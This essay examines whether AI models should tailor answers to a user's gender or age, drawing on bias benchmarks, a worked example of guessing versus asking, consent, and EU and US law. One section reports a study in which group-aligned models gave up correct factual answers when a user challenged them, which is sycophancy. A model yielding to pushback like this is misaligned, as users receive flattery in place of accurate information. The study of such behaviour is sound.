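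Two scores summarize the answers:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where a difference between the groups matters, A counts the answers that pick the right group, B counts those that pick the wrong group, and C counts those that pick neither. For questions where the groups should be treated alike, D and E count the answers that single out one group or the other. Suppose a model always singles out a group and picks the right one whenever there is one. On 1,000 questions of each kind, its DiffAware is a perfect 1, but its CtxtAware is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5.

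GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these tests. Across ten models, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware, sometimes even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not.

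*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware scores on four sets of questions about values ranged from 17% to 77%, but fell to 0–9% when the model was reminded to be unbiased and not rely on stereotypes.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognize the differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 comparisons, but it could also lead models to treat groups differently when they should have treated them the same. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware rose from 77% to 90% while its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Those figures imply that it answered about 14% of the equal-treatment questions correctly, down from 44%.

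Training can also improve accuracy. *DART* (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%, but found that gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations, which the researchers then had to find and repair. They also warn that their automatic checks for harm were not designed for answers that need to mention groups.

This work is a limited guide to gender and age because Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for either, and many of the questions concern race or religion. The questions also name the groups they are about, so a model can correctly answer a question about whom the draft applied to without information about the user's gender. Difference awareness is a good reason not to erase information about women and men from a model, but it does little to justify guessing a user's gender. The user's own sex matters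 in fewer cases, such as when the same symptoms are more worrying in a woman than in a man.

### What a guess is worth

An example shows what a model can gain from guessing. Suppose a service has two equally large groups of users, A and B, and can write in two styles. Style A suits 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and style B suits only the rest.

If everyone gets style A, it suits half of all users. Now suppose that a program guesses each user's group correctly 80% of the time and chooses the style to match. The share of users who get a style that suits them is

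0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

So 62% are well served, and 38% still are not. The table compares this with asking users for their group or preferred style, assuming everyone answers truthfully.

| Method | Group A well served | Group B well served | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A for all | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Guess the group | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Ask for the group | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ask for the preferred style | 100% | 100% | 100% |

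Guessing a user's group helps group B a lot and hurts group A a little. Some people in group A who liked the default lose it because the program misclassifies them. Asking users for their group prevents those mistakes, but 30% of users still get the wrong style because they don't share their group's usual preference.

Some users won't answer a question about style, and some won't know what they want. But if those who don't answer get style A and are otherwise typical users, asking does better than guessing once 24% of users answer, and better than knowing everyone's group once 40% answer.

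The example also favors guessing by assuming that the program is equally accurate for both groups. Llama recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women from their ChatGPT histories. If the program had those rates, with men as group A, and gave every unrecognized user the other group's style, it would serve 66% of men and 50% of women well.

The assumed difference between the groups is also large. Most differences in wording between women and men are so small that any one of them can identify an author's gender at most about 54% of the time. If preferences differed that little, so that each style suited 54% of its own group and 46% of the other, the 80% accurate guess would give 52.4% of users a style that suits them. That is hardly better than ignoring gender, and the service would have to profile everyone to achieve it.

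### Averages and individuals

A common objection to conditioning is that a group's average misdescribes its members, such as the 30% for whom even a correct label fails. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for opinions in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They asked seven models to predict how 1,000 people had answered 55 questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In one condition, the models received each person's age, education, occupation and similar details, but not gender.

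Profiles improved the predictions of five models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation between its predictions and people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the average for the person's group than the person's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when Zhong and colleagues compared people with other members of the same group.

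They call this pattern stereotyping, but part of it is unavoidable. For someone who knows only that a person is 60 and went to university, the best prediction, on average, is close to the typical answer for such people. Even a perfect forecaster with only this profile would therefore make predictions that vary less than real people's answers. The result shows how little a profile reveals about an individual, but doesn't by itself show that the model exaggerates group differences.

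Zhong and colleagues recommend using a person's conversations instead of a profile. When they replaced the profiles with simulated conversations, the figure for GPT-5.1 fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. However, the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 with conversations about careers and 0.574 with conversations about investing, both lower than with no information about the person. Its predictions had moved away from the group average without getting closer to the individual. With 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group average, but that test measured only the distance from the average.

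Defenders of conditioning can reply that a group label is only a starting point, which the model should drop once it has better evidence. That is reasonable for a new user, but only if the model does drop the label when the user's own words contradict it. In experiments with hobbies, however, stereotyped topics could override a gender the user had stated.

### Labels and consent

Another objection is that the available labels exclude people. In 2021, Sunipa Dev and colleagues surveyed non-binary people about the harms of language technology that treats gender as binary, and warned that such technology can contribute to erasing their identities. Welch and colleagues followed Brian Larson's 2017 recommendations on using gender as a variable and described the limits of their own labels. They put Reddit users who hadn't called themselves a man or a woman in an "unknown" group, which mixes non-binary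 people with women and men who had never mentioned their gender.

Letting people describe themselves in their own words would avoid forcing them into two categories, but it wouldn't supply the missing data. A model that accepts "non-binary" in a text box may still have learned little from non-binary people, or have learned to treat them worse. In one comparison of seven models, users who said they were non-binary got slightly less accurate answers to medical questions than women or men did.

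Welch and colleagues also suggest that using people's demographics may be acceptable if people volunteer the information and understand that it will change the predictions they get. Guessing the information instead adds the risk of assigning someone to the wrong group, and the same methods could help to profile or watch a population. Even labels taken from people's own statements can be wrong. When Welch and colleagues manually checked 100 users, the gender labels were correct for 94% of them.

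One reply is that people constantly adapt to one another without asking permission, and a chat model has to respond to a user's words. Nobody needs to consent to a simple answer to a simply worded question. A stored label is different because it can affect later answers on unrelated subjects, and the user may never learn that it exists. Consent to one use of a label also doesn't cover other uses. For example, someone who gives their age to get suitable medical advice hasn't agreed to have it change the salary advice they get.

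### Who is harmed, and how

In a 2020 review cited by Wang and colleagues, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticized research on language technology for leaving "bias" poorly defined. They asked researchers to explain which system behaviors are harmful, to whom, how and why. The answers differ among the cases that the phrase "conditioning on gender" covers.

If a model mistakes a woman for a man and writes to her more bluntly, she may be mildly annoyed and can ask for a different tone. If it advises a woman to ask for a lower salary than an equally qualified man, she could lose money without ever seeing the advice he got. And if it writes to every woman about family and to every man about careers, it can reinforce a stereotype even when each reader likes the message, so a survey of user satisfaction would miss the harm.

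Audits of targeted messages, such as Islam's, give some support to the worry that conditioning entrenches stereotypes. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, which tested eight models that take spoken input and can pick up a speaker's age and gender from the voice. Adding a written label with the speaker's age or gender made the models better at tailoring answers on request, but also made their answers more stereotyped when no tailoring was requested. Some of the stereotyping remained when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, which suggests that much of it comes from the underlying language model and not from the voice.

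Ambilduke and colleagues also found that researchers disagree about what counts as a fault. One earlier benchmark rewarded models for adapting to a speaker's gender without being asked, while a test for bias could penalize the same behavior. Ambilduke and colleagues resolve this by treating personalization by age or gender as desirable only when the user asks for it.

Even then, they looked for tasks that didn't rely on stereotypes. For gender, they used health questions whose answers depend on sex, and products that were identical except for being labeled for women or men. For age, they only distinguished between children and adults. They left out a separate style for elderly people because designing one would have required assumptions about their abilities.

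### Models aligned with women or men

Developers can also build a group's views into the model itself. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the views of 13 groups of Americans, including women and men but not age groups. For each question, taken from Pew Research Center surveys, the training rewarded the group's most common answer over the alternatives.

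After training, the models' preferred answer to new questions matched women's most common answer 48.2% of the time, up from 39.0%, and men's 43.6% of the time, up from 40.8%. The same amount of training raised the match rate about three times as much for women as for men, and the rise was larger for women in all four models. Zhao and colleagues don't call this unfair in itself, because the groups' answers may differ in how consistent they are or how far they are from the original model's answers. Adding a one-line label to the prompt had almost no effect on the match rate for either group.

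They then tested whether the training also affected sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In these tests they didn't tell the trained models which group the models represented. One test challenged the model's answer to a factual question with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Another used Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged at fault in a conflict.

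Some effects of the training persisted on factual questions that contained no demographic information, so the models couldn't have been reacting to signs of the user's politics. Models aligned with Democrats changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10.1% of the challenged questions, on average, compared with 13.1% for models aligned with Republicans. The difference had the same direction in all four models.

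For gender, the evidence of lasting side effects is weak. The corresponding figures were 12.9% for models aligned with women and 12.0% for those aligned with men, and the order was reversed in one of the four models. The Reddit test is harder to interpret because human readers could infer the author's gender from 22 of 120 posts that had passed an automatic filter for gender clues. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once per group, so chance differences in training could explain some results. Training on randomly chosen groups of respondents would show how large such differences are.

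The method also leaves out many people it is supposed to represent. The survey data offered only two genders, and Zhao and colleagues excluded anyone who had given neither. They also trained the models to reject every answer except a group's most common one. If 45% of women choose one answer, 40% another and 15% a third, the "women's" model learns to reject the answers that 55% of women chose. Women and men also often agree. Only 450 of the 1,065 training questions were usable and had different most common answers for women and men.

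### What the law covers

Laws on profiling and discrimination apply to only some of these uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behavior. A system that guesses users' ages to predict what they want would fit that definition. People can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Choosing simpler words for a user would be very unlikely to have such an effect.

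The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities if they distort behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Persuasive messages that exploit an older person's confusion about a contract could fall under this ban, but a warmer tone alone would not.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating by sex, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Wang and colleagues note that federal law allows exceptions, such as when a job requires a particular characteristic. These laws mainly govern employers, so they don't settle whether a chatbot may give women and men different salary advice. The age law also wouldn't protect a 25-year-old if a model advised them to ask for a lower salary than an older applicant.

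### Asking, guessing or leaving it out

When a model gives salary advice, the applicant's gender and age shouldn't change the figure. In tests, a stated age did change it, so telling a chatbot one's age can cost a user money. A model may rightly use such information in one answer and still need to ignore it in the next.

A user's stated preference is usually a better guide to tone, length and difficulty than a group label. "Explain this without mathematics" works equally well for a child, a pensioner or a tired engineer, and it doesn't reveal the user's age. The model can also start with a plain answer and offer more detail. Stating preferences takes some effort, and users who don't know what to ask for may get less out of the system, so it helps to offer choices early.

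A user's stated sex or age is useful when it affects the right answer, as with some medical questions. The model can prompt the user for this information, give the reason, and use the reply to answer that question. If the user declines, the model can describe how the answer would differ between groups.

Guessing a user's gender to choose a style is harder to justify than guessing age to protect children. The gain from adapting the style is likely to be small, and users can say what they want. A child, however, may have a reason to give a false age, and the harm can be serious. ChatGPT predicts age to protect minors, but adults it mistakes for minors give up some privacy to correct the error.
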